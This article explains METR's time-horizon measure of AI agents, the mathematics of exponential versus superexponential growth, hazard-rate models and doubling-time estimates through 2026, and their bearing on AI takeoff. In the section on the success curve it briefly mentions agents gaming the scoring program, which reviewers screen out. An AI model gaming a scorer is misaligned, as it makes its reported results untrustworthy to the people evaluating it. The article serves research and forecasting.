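# Is the Length of Tasks AI Agents Can Complete Growing Exponentially or Faster, and What Would Each Say About AI Takeoff?

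## How the time horizon of an AI agent is measured

The time horizon of an AI agent is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task step by step without human help. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024.

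Researchers disagree about whether the time horizon of AI agents is growing exponentially, with a constant doubling time, or superexponentially, with a doubling time that keeps getting shorter. A one-hour horizon has to double a little over seven times to reach one working month, or 167 hours. This would take more than four years at seven months per doubling, or about two and a half years at four months per doubling. If each doubling comes sooner than the one before, it could take a good deal less.

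The answer bears on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In a gradual takeoff, capabilities rise at a roughly steady rate, the passage takes years, and each new generation of systems is a modest step beyond one that people have already studied. In an accelerating takeoff, each gain shortens the wait for the next, and the passage could take months. The usual explanation for the acceleration is that AI systems do a growing share of AI research, so better systems speed up the development of their successors. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this kind of acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such a feedback loop would shorten the doubling time of task length, but other causes could shorten it too, and a loop could also start after a long period of steady doubling.

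Much of the public argument about takeoff relies on METR's chart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such extrapolations are badly misleading, but agrees that other famous charts predicting a fast takeoff often use the same concept and data.

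### Tasks and human times

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with written instructions, a program that scores the result, and often some code or data to start from. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, which consists of machine learning research problems of eight hours each. The other 66 are single actions of one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these to measure early models like GPT-3, which failed every task in the other two collections.

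For example, one nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from sample files. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing code for a graphics processor, with a goal of a thirtyfold improvement.

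METR has since revised the task set twice. The January 2026 version (TH1.1) has 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The November 2026 version (TH2) adds far longer tasks, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is based on TH2.

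METR then measures how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents get. On the HCAST tasks, baseliners earn bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. For the 2025 paper, METR used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours of work.

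A task's human completion time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary mean is 75 minutes. The geometric mean suits the data because people's times on a task tend to differ by ratios (one person takes twice as long as another) more than by fixed amounts. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts AI success better than the ordinary mean does. For the RE-Bench tasks, the time is fixed instead. Everyone gets eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score that people reached in about that time.

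When a task has no usable human time, perhaps because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks in TH1.1 at 29%.

### The success curve

The agent then attempts every task several times, since a language model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR later switched to six. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The run ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up its allowance. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring program.

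METR fits a curve to these results, separately for each agent:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a task and $t$ is the task's human completion time. METR chooses $h$ and $\beta$ so that the curve matches the agent's successes and failures as closely as possible. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR also weights each task in a family of $n$ similar tasks by $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that twenty variations on one puzzle do not dominate the fit.

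With natural logarithms, the same formula has a simpler form in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, makes a convenient example. METR's original figures for it were about 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so $(59/15)^\beta = 4$, which gives a $\beta$ of about 1.01. Since that is so close to 1, the odds of success are roughly 59 minutes divided by the length of the task. For a four-hour task this is 59/240, or about 1 to 4, which is a success rate of just under 20%. Other lengths follow in the same way:

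| Human completion time | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 19% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

The last row can be roughly checked against the seven eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, on which Kwa and colleagues recorded an average success rate of 4% for this model. Seven tasks of one kind cannot settle much, but they illustrate how the curve smooths over uneven data. Success rates also differ sharply between tasks of under a minute and longer ones.

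One reason to measure tasks by length is that length predicts agents' success fairly well. The logarithm of the time a task takes humans accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the measure, suggests this is because agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge that any single step requires. Length also puts very different models on one scale. Psychologists fit similar curves to exam results in item response theory, but they estimate the difficulty of each question from the answers. METR sets difficulty in advance by human time, so the result is in minutes and hours, and adding a new model does not change the horizons of the old ones.

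### 50% and 80% horizons

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. For the models in the 2025 paper, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The gap matters to anyone who wants to rely on an agent, since a 50% success rate is poor for most purposes. It has mattered less so far for estimating growth, because the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate in the 2025 data, every 207 days at 50% and every 204 days at 80%.

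The formula gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 99% horizon of about 38 seconds, but METR does not publish horizons at such high reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them properly would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the short tasks had faulty scoring programs, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

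Very long horizons are also hard to measure. To locate the 50% point, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails about half the time, and it has few of these for the strongest models. METR warns that TH1.1 estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, but lower estimates can also be imprecise. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in early March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

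### From horizons to a doubling time

METR's chart plots each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. On an ordinary scale, the early models would all lie along the bottom, so METR uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same height. Exponential growth then looks like a straight line, and superexponential growth looks like a line that bends upward.

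Kwa and colleagues estimate the doubling time from all the frontier models, meaning those with the best measured result when they came out. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon by least squares and divide the logarithm of 2 by its slope, which gives 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. GPT-2 and o3 alone would give 193 days, since they are about 11.7 doublings and 2,253 days apart. The two-model figure is shorter because o3 lies above the line.

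Release dates are used only in this last step. Fitting the individual curves does not assume that later models do better, so, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, the exponential growth is an entirely empirical finding. But fitting a straight line does assume a constant doubling time for the period it covers, because the line has only one slope.

The slope of the trend is also more certain than the individual horizons. Nearly all the models are tested on the same tasks, so if those tasks happen to be easy for AI, all the horizons rise together and the slope hardly changes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, even though a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

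Forecasts depend far more on the doubling time than on the measured horizon of any one model. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. That is eight doublings short of one working month, so at 218 days per doubling, a model would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon was only half as long, the date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If the true doubling time is twice as long, the date would be another 4.8 years later.

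### Common misreadings

An agent's time horizon does not take into account how long the agent itself works. Despite the name, a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works on its own for two hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error.

Many short tasks do not add up to one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people (or a thousand copies of a model) could each solve one. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

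The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average over tasks as well as over attempts, so an agent does not have an even chance on every task of that length. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again on a two-hour task may therefore help a lot or not at all, depending on the task.

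Finally, a time horizon applies only to the kinds of task in METR's set. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a programmer's day of work. Most jobs involve other people, goals that can't be scored automatically, and knowledge of the project that METR's baseliners lack. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real repairs from one of METR's code repositories, and one repair that took a maintainer five minutes took a contractor 81. Because METR measures task length by how long people without that knowledge take, a task it rates at 81 minutes may take five for the person who would otherwise have done it.

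## Steady and shortening doubling times: the mathematics and the reasons offered for each

If the time horizon grows exponentially, its value after $t$ months is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

where $H_0$ is the horizon at the start and $D$ is the doubling time. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours and the doubling time is four months. One working month (167 hours) is then 3.4 doublings away, which take 13.5 months. One working year (2,000 hours) is about seven doublings away, or 28 months.

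Superexponential growth needs one more number. A common assumption is that each doubling takes a fixed fraction $r$ of the time that the previous one took. With $r = 0.9$ and a first doubling of four months, the next takes 3.6 months, the one after that 3.24, and so on. The time for $n$ doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

$$t_n = D + Dr + \dots + Dr^{n-1} = \frac{D(1-r^n)}{1-r}$$

As $n$ grows, $r^n$ shrinks toward zero, so the total never exceeds $D/(1-r)$, which is 40 months in this example. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 40 months, and at the end of them the horizon is infinite. Solving for the horizon gives

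$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-m}, \qquad T = \frac{D}{1-r}, \qquad m = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (1/r)}$$

With $r = 0.9$, $m$ is about 6.6. The table compares several values of $r$, all starting from 16 hours with a first doubling that takes four months.

| Each doubling takes | Months to one working month | Months to one working year | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| as long as the last | 13.5 | 28 | never |
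| 5% less time | 12.7 | 24 | 80 |
| 10% less time | 12.0 | 21 | 40 |
| 20% less time | 10.6 | 16 | 20 |

The value of $r$ has little effect on the date of a one-month horizon, but it almost entirely determines the date of an infinite one. A forecaster who is unsure whether each doubling takes 5% or 10% less time than the last can still predict next year's horizon fairly well, but can't tell whether the horizon becomes infinite in three years or in seven.

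For the same reason, the curves are hard to tell apart at first. After one year, steady doubling gives a horizon of 128 hours, while doublings that shorten by 10% give 167 hours. The second is 1.3 times the first, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. After two years the ratio is 6.5. After three years, steady doubling gives a horizon of about four working years, while shortening doublings give 30,000 working years.

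A superexponential curve doesn't have to reach infinity at a finite date. If the doubling time fell from four months toward a floor of three, growth would speed up for a while and then settle into a faster exponential. A fixed $r$ is a convenient assumption, but no theory requires the doubling time to shorten that way.

With a trend break, the growth is exponential on both sides of a date $t_b$, but with different doubling times:

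$$H(t) = \begin{cases} H_b \cdot 2^{(t-t_b)/D_1} & \text{before } t_b \\ H_b \cdot 2^{(t-t_b)/D_2} & \text{after } t_b \end{cases}$$

where $H_b$ is the horizon at the break. Suppose the doubling time is seven months at first and four months later. A break gets from one to the other at once. A superexponential curve with $r = 0.9$ takes 30 months and about five doublings. At that point both have a doubling time of four months, but the broken line keeps it, while the curve goes to infinity 40 months later. David Rein, a METR researcher, leaned toward a break in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from autumn 2025. Rein's best guess, held with very low confidence, was that the trend had moved to a four-month doubling time and was still just exponential. Rein also called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate straight lines to 10 or 15 models.

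With so few models, much of the disagreement is about why horizons grow, because knowing the cause gives some reason to expect one growth curve over another.

### The infinite-horizon argument

One argument for superexponential growth doesn't rely on data. Kwa and colleagues imagine an artificial general intelligence that can complete every task human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50% however long the task, so its 50% horizon is infinite. An exponentially growing horizon is finite on every date. If anyone ever builds such a system, growth must therefore become faster than exponential before then.

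This is true, but it leaves the timing open. At four months per doubling, a 16-hour horizon grows to 80,000 hours, or a 40-year working life, in just over four years. Growth could stay exponential until then and only afterwards speed up sharply. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a faster-than-exponential trend to an exponential one when forecasting when AI will manage a month or a year of work.

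It also depends on how one defines the horizon at great lengths. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes the people who succeed at it. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work, but most mathematicians who tried to prove it failed, so it was hardly a seven-year task for mathematicians in general. An AI that could do half of the tasks that take a successful person a decade might well be better than any human and still have a finite horizon. People's success rates fall with length even on METR's much shorter tasks. In the data from the 2025 paper, baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of around an hour and a half, so an AI that only matched a baseliner on every task would not have an infinite horizon.

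### Fewer new skills at each doubling

AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents* suggests that going from one-week to two-week tasks may require more new skills than going from one-year to two-year tasks. Someone who can run a project for a year has already learned to plan, keep records, notice when an approach is failing and recover from it, and it is hard to name another skill that a second year would require.

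Suppose that models acquire skills at a constant rate of $v$ per month, and that doubling number $n$ requires $s_n$ skills that shorter tasks did not. The doubling then takes $s_n/v$ months. If every doubling requires 10% fewer new skills than the last, it also takes 10% less time, even if model developers work no faster, and the horizon becomes infinite once models have learned all the skills.

Nobody has counted the skills, though, and both assumptions could fail. The skills that matter for long projects may be few but slow to acquire. A model that practices one-hour tasks can get feedback on thousands of attempts in a day, but on a year-long project it learns only much later whether its early decisions were good. It also has far less recorded material to learn from, since people publish finished programs more often than full records of how they made them. If the remaining skills are slower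 to acquire, $v$ would fall along with $s_n$, and the doubling time might not change.

The argument should also apply to horizons models have already passed. Going from one minute to two presumably takes more new skills than going from one hour to two. GPT-2 and o3 are 11.7 doublings and 74 months apart. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the first would have taken about ten and a half months and the last a little over three. A long stretch of steady doubling in the early data would therefore count against the argument, at least in its simple form.

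### AI that speeds up AI research

The other common reason to expect acceleration is that AI will help develop its successors. Kwa and colleagues describe compute and researcher time as the two main inputs to AI research. AI systems could stand in for research engineers, make training more efficient, or both. Kwa and colleagues thought it likely that much of this work would be automated once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up the remaining progress to a one-month horizon. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the horizon also grows superexponentially.

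The feedback-loop argument differs from the skills argument in what it implies for takeoff. If long tasks need fewer new skills, horizons can rise sharply while AI research continues at the same pace. A feedback loop speeds up the research itself, and with it everything else AI companies are trying to improve. So a horizon curve that bends upward would not, on its own, be evidence of a feedback loop.

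For feedback to make each doubling 10% shorter than the last, the pace of progress has to rise by 11% with each doubling, or roughly double over the seven doublings from 16 hours to a working year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, offers the guess that a model with a six-month horizon could probably speed up a company's internal research and development by a factor of about two. But research is only one source of progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of compute by about 3.5 per year. The amount of compute has grown at a similar rate, three- to fourfold a year. If each accounts for half of progress, doubling the speed of research makes progress as a whole only 1.5 times as fast. Spread over the six doublings from 16 hours to six months, that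 would make each doubling 6% or 7% shorter than the last.

These rough numbers assume that AI gives no speed-up at 16 hours and gets steadily more useful after that. Research might instead be held up by whatever AI can't yet do, such as choosing which experiments are worth running, and then speed up abruptly once AI can do the last of those things. Compute might also hold it up. Rein told AXRP that compute and data could be such strong complements to labor that a company with several orders of magnitude more AI researchers would still be badly bottlenecked. He had used a horizon of about 40 hours as a rough threshold for concern, but became less confident in it after a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

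### Compute growth

Compute used in AI has grown exponentially, which offers a simple reason for horizons to do the same. According to Kwa and colleagues, the training compute of the most impressive language models rose at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025. Rein suggested to AXRP that the horizon trend is closer to an economic model than to a machine learning benchmark, because competing companies spend exponentially more money and capabilities rise as a result, for as long as the economy can supply that money.

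Whitfill and colleagues turn this idea into a model. The horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute, and new ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After some time, the efficiency of the algorithms settles into growing in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate $g_C$, the horizon grows at the rate

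$$g_H = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_C$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The parameter $\lambda$ measures how much experimental compute speeds up research, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Since horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that $\gamma$ was constant too. If compute growth then halves, horizon growth also halves, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

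Whitfill and colleagues checked whether $\gamma$ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share training methods, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, after allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. This rose to 95% after a correction for training runs that did not balance model size and data optimally. These results are reasonable support for a constant $\gamma$, but they cover only two families, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and there is some sign of leveling off at the top.

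They estimated the effect of a slowdown using OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month horizon at 80% arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer for longer horizons and higher success rates because more of the required growth happens during the slowdown. The pace before 2028 also matters a great deal, since with a four-month doubling time, horizons could pass one month in 2027, before the slowdown starts.

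The model assumes that AI won't speed up its own development, so it can't be used to settle whether that will happen. It treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. In a variant that includes labor, horizon growth also depends on how fast the labor supply grows. If the growth rate of the AI research workforce rose each year, doubling times would then shorten.

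Strict proportionality has a further problem. *METR Time Horizons* points out that horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, up from threefold before, although companies were not increasing compute costs any faster. Something other than total compute must have changed.

### Reinforcement learning as a one-time gain

The leading proposed explanation for the faster growth is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. Kwa and colleagues suggested this in 2025, noting that developers had begun using it to train models to take long sequences of actions. They were unsure whether the faster growth would last. The training could give a one-time boost from easy improvements, after which growth would slow again. Or, if it lengthens horizons more efficiently than earlier methods did, growth could stay above the old trend.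 They thought the second outcome more likely.

The case for a one-time gain is that reinforcement learning started from a very small share of the compute budget. Suppose a company devotes 1% of its compute to it and multiplies that amount by ten every year, while its total compute grows 3.5-fold. The share rises to 3%, 8%, 23% and then 67%. After four years the share has little room left to grow, and reinforcement learning can soon grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that the doubling time would start to lengthen in 2026 and return to about seven months in 2027. According to the essay, the same would happen if the recent gains came mainly from letting models use more compute while they work on a problem.

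A temporary speed-up of this kind permanently raises horizons above the old trend. Two years of doubling every three and a half months leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months would. If growth then returns to its old rate, models stay about two years ahead of where they would have been. On a logarithmic chart, this looks like a straight line with a step in it. Someone looking at the chart halfway through the speed-up could easily mistake the step for the start of a superexponential curve.

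A reader of the essay thought the 80% horizons already had this shape, stagnating after GPT-4, rising quickly as reinforcement learning scaled up, and returning to their earlier slope after o3. The 50% horizons did not show such a clear slowdown, though someone suggested in the essay's replies that noise had inflated the latest of them. If doubling times stay near four months or get shorter through 2027, either the one-time explanation is wrong or reinforcement learning had more room to grow than the essay assumed.

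### The half-life of an agent

None of these explanations says why an agent that can do a two-hour task should fail at a four-hour one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. An agent has some fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

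$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them usually means failing the whole task.

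The model predicts the horizon at any other success rate from the 50% horizon alone. The 80% horizon should be about a third as long, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, while METR's figure is 15 minutes. Ord also calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about one year after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon about four years after.

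In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. New fits to METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

The scale $s$ stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The shape $k$ is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls during the task, and above 1 if it rises. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. For humans, $k$ was about 0.37, meaning that people who get through the early part of a task are less likely than AI agents to fail later. Newer models had much better values of $s$ than older ones, but nearly the same $k$.

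The next table applies the different curves to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three have the same 50% horizon.

| Human completion time | METR's curve | Constant hazard | Falling hazard ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% | 74% |
| 59 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 19% | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% | 9% |

The model's actual 4% success rate on the eight-hour research tasks is well above what a constant hazard predicts but below what the other two curves predict. The choice of curve matters even more for short tasks. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the data do not clearly favor either. There is therefore little basis for deciding how long a task to give an agent that needs to be right 99% of the time.

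The finding that hazards fall during a task may be mistaken, because a success curve compares different tasks, and some are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of ten minutes on half of them and ten hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 74% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. The curve flattens because the agent already fails nearly all the harder tasks at one hour, so its success rate on them can barely fall further at two hours. This makes the agent look more reliable the longer it works, even though its hazard on each task is constant. Ord mentioned this effect in a footnote to the first paper.

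Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if METR's fitted slope $\beta$ is less than 1, a falling, a constant and a rising hazard can all produce exactly the same success curve, given a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks. More data of the same kind would therefore not distinguish them. In one simulation with a constant hazard and tasks of varied difficulty, the standard Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, which wrongly indicates a falling hazard like the one the earlier fits had found.

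Repeated runs can help separate the two effects. If tasks vary a lot in difficulty, two runs on the same task will usually both succeed or both fail. Zhao used METR's repeated runs in this way and found no evidence that hazards fall. The estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's original data. The result is weaker in TH1.1, and it disappears when the analysis is restricted to tasks that METR timed with human baseliners.

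Even this requires a further assumption, that the first hour of an eight-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which a 24-step problem was exactly the first half of a 48-step problem. The open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole problem, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. For another open model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on 48 steps fell by 31 percentage points when they were the first half of a 96-step problem. The assumption failed in all four of Zhao's experiments. The largest cause seems to have been the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. Arithmetic chains differ greatly from software projects, but they show that a long task can be harder from its first steps. A success curve can't show this because it records only whether the agent finished.

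### From error rates to horizon growth

For growth, the most useful result of this work is the link between small errors and long horizons. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a version with separate steps. If every step fails with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the number of steps that an agent can complete with probability $q$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

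The 50% horizon is 34 steps with a 2% error rate per step, 69 with 1%, and 138 with 0.5%. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon at every success rate. Ord uses this to explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same speed.

It also explains why steady improvement can look dramatic. Raising the success rate on each step from 98% to 99% doubles the length of task an agent can complete. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks the agent's code every few hours of human-equivalent work and wants the code to be right each time. Success can't go above 100%, so this engineer gains less and less from better models. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible, and keeps gaining as long as the error rate falls.

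Error rates tend to fall as a power of compute, and compute has grown exponentially. Together, these trends make the error rate fall by the same percentage each year, so the horizon grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time, without needing a feedback loop.

The account explains the shape of the trend better than its speed. Using a standard scaling law for language models, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute. With compute and algorithms each contributing a factor of about 3.5 a year, that increase would take close to two years, but horizons have doubled in seven months or less. Predicting the next word evidently differs from completing the next step of a task, and agents must have improved in ways the scaling law does not cover.

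Better recovery from mistakes is one possible reason for doubling times to shorten. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and never notices has a 50% horizon of 69 steps. If it catches and repairs 90% of its errors, the horizon is about 690 steps, and if it catches 99%, about 6,900. The horizon could therefore become extremely long even if the agent kept making mistakes at the same rate. Growth could be superexponential if the share of errors left unrepaired shrank by a larger percentage every year.

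Agents have become better at recovering from their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that more than a third of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 out of 32 for o1. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a related weakness in models that answer without reasoning first. When the experimenters planted errors in a model's earlier work, it made more errors later, and larger models did no better. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Removing it would have lengthened horizons when developers switched to reasoning models, but a developer can remove it only once, so the gain fits a break in the trend better than continuing acceleration.

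The effect of a lower hazard on the horizon also depends on the Weibull shape parameter $k$. Halving the hazard at every point in a task multiplies the horizon by $2^{1/k}$, which is 3.2 if $k$ is 0.6, 2 if $k$ is 1, and 1.4 if $k$ is 2. If $k$ stays the same, a hazard that falls by a constant percentage each year still produces exponential growth, and $k$ affects only the doubling time. If $k$ fell from one generation of models to the next, the same percentage cut in the hazard would multiply the horizon by a larger factor each time, and growth would speed up. The Weibull fits that Ord discusses show no such decline in $k$, but if Zhao is right, they could not have measured how the hazard changes within a task.

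## Benchmark measurements of the doubling time, 2019 to November 2026

METR has estimated the doubling time on three successive task sets, and its headline figure fell from about seven months in March 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026. The estimate depends heavily on where the trend line starts. METR's January 2026 data give 6.4 months for a line starting in 2019, but 2.9 months for one starting in 2024.

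### The seven-month trend

For the first estimate, Kwa and colleagues tested 12 frontier models and four near-frontier models. To see how much the 207-day result depended on their choice of tasks, they recalculated it 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of task families, tasks within those families, and runs. The spread of the results gave the 95% interval.

The doubling time varied even in the early years. METR's estimates were two seconds for GPT-2 (February 2019), nine seconds for GPT-3 (May 2020), 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 (March 2022) and about five minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023). The doubling times between successive models were roughly seven, eleven and four months. A single year of four-month doublings is therefore not much evidence that the trend has changed.

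The early part of the trend also depends on the very short tasks that METR wrote for weak models. As a check, Kwa and colleagues left those tasks out and fitted a line only to models from 2023 to 2025. This line showed growth about 20% faster than over the whole period, and it matched the earlier results reasonably well when extended backward.

Some results already suggested faster growth. The doubling time for the 2024 models alone was 143 days. OpenAI's o3 was well above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), a gap that would be very unlikely if the old trend still held. The result held when Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real programming problems, the doubling time was only about 70 days, but they thought the human times for its easiest problems were too low, which would make growth look faster than it was.

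Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster, recent trend because only seven frontier models had come out in 2024 and 2025. They forecast a one-month horizon in mid-2029 if the long-run trend held, but most likely in 2027 if the recent trend continued, with some chance of late 2026.

### The 2025 models

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did not settle the matter. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The previous best was 1 hour 50 minutes, for xAI's Grok 4, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong.

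Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February would have given about 100 minutes by August, and doubling every four months would have given about 150 minutes. GPT-5's result fell between the two, and its 95% interval of 68 to 281 minutes includes both, so people could reasonably take it as evidence for either rate.

Whether progress in 2025 looked fast also depended on what people had expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, which is about 50% faster than the historical rate. But ryan_greenblatt had also seen fairly good arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring the horizon to eight hours by then, and GPT-5 was nearly two doublings short of that.

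One reader of the LessWrong thread thought GPT-5 was strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*. That curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, and GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Reaching four hours by then would have required more than three doublings in under five months. METR's 80% estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was still only about an hour. This counts against a very steep curve, but a less steep superexponential curve could fit GPT-5's result.

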